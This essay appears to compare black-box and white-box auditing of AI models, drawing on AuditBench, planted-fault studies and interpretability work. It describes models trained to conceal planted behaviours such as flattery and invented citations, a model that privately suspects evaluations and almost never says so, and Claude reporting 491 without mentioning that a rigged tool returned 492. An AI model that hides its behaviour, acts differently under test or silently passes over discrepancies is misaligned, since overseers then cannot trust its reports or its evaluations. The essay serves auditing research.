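The study's white-box condition is too small to settle much. GPT-6 Astra received the weights of two neural networks and wrote formulas that imitate them. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' output, compared with 94.7% using queries alone. Neither network had a planted fault, so the comparison doesn't test whether weights help to find one. Inspecting weights couldn't have revealed the faults planted elsewhere in the study, because Liu and Yang altered the predictions after the model had computed them.

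Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), is a better test of that question. They trained a small network on simulated records that missed some deaths among older women who worked as farmers. GPT-6 Astra identified the affected group in all six runs where it could do calculations, and it did as well with only the network's predictions as with its weights.

This result should not be expected to carry over fully to language models. The stroke models have 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no questions, and the auditor can change one at a time and get an exact number back. A ten-token prompt for a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 has about $10^{53}$ possible versions, and the model replies with text rather than a number. The result carries over best when an investigator can vary a few inputs and measure one output, such as the score a hiring assistant gives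 to the same application under different names.

### The insufficiency argument

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before any of these experiments, that testers can't learn enough about a model from queries alone. Testers can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures such as backdoors. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Testers also can't tell from outputs whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter around it, and they get little guidance on how to fix it.

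White-box access lets an auditor search for harmful inputs with gradients, study the model's internals, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that don't appear in normal use. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the developer's test results, which they call outside-the-box access.

AuditBench supports the claim that black-box access is insufficient, since even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. It gives much less support to the claim that internal access supplies what is missing. On the models trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training, no black-box or internal tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

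That doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, because the agent couldn't run gradient-based searches, fine-tune the model or compare it with the original Llama. Comparing activations with the original model had worked well for the agents in Minder and colleagues' tests. White-box access also includes everything black-box access allows, so an investigator who finds the internals distracting can ignore them.

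One of their examples is less convincing. They suggest that if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact in its activations, so some classifier would nearly always succeed. That success wouldn't show that the model uses the information in its answers.

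*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), written by a professional algorithm auditor, rejects the whole argument. It holds that an audit should decide whether a system is harming people, and that whoever repairs the system should find the faulty part. That division of labour is reasonable, and the clinical results fit it quite well. However, the auditor works with all the available records of how a system has treated real people, which is more than an API provides.

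*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because queries give concrete evidence about the system being audited. It also considers when an auditor needs more access.

One such context may be testing a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Claude almost never wrote this suspicion down, so someone reading only the outputs would have missed it. No one can check directly what Claude suspected, but the measure fell, as expected, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic.

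### Finding a fault and explaining it

Nearly all of these success rates are for discovering what a model does. An AuditBench agent succeeds if it writes that the model invents citations about AI safety, even if it doesn't know why. Someone who starts from a failure output already knows what the model did and wants to know the cause. Apart from the NLA test, these experiments give little direct evidence about finding causes.

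Two faults that nobody planted are more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts for unexpected behaviour and found that some models kept writing after their reply and made up the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stricter concealment training. The cause was a bug in the training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% of replies to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. They found and fixed this fault without reading any activations, but they needed the training data.

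The other fault was that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, researchers asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The reply alone doesn't show whether Claude was hiding a discrepancy it had noticed or had relied on its own arithmetic.

NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then looked back at that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph also showed that Claude's earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

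An outsider could test part of this explanation through the API by using sums that Claude can't do without the tool. If Claude then reported the tool's wrong answers, that would support the idea that its own earlier answer was responsible. But the outsider would first have to think of the explanation, which in this case came from the internal evidence.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Which tool finds a planted fault can depend on how researchers planted it. In AuditBench, sampling batches of raw completions succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that were trained on documents and then given the milder concealment training. These models had learned from thousands of texts describing their own behaviour, so it's unsurprising that they revealed it when continuing a text. Training data rarely describes a natural fault in this way, so the models trained on conversations are probably a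 better guide to natural faults. The tools helped much less on those models.

White-box results may be flattering too, because narrow fine-tuning leaves easily read traces, as it did in the first secret-word models.

Planted faults also appear often enough to be found. Agents reliably uncovered some of AuditBench's behaviours, such as flattery, through chat alone. An agent limited to 25,000 tokens is unlikely to come across a failure as rare as the Qwen upload, whatever tools it has. The agents in AuditBench also knew there was something to find.

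A fairer comparison would start from a recorded failure that nobody planted. One group of investigators would get API access, another would get the weights, and both would predict which new prompts cause the same failure. None of these studies did this, so their success rates are a poor guide to how much open weights help once someone has the bad output.
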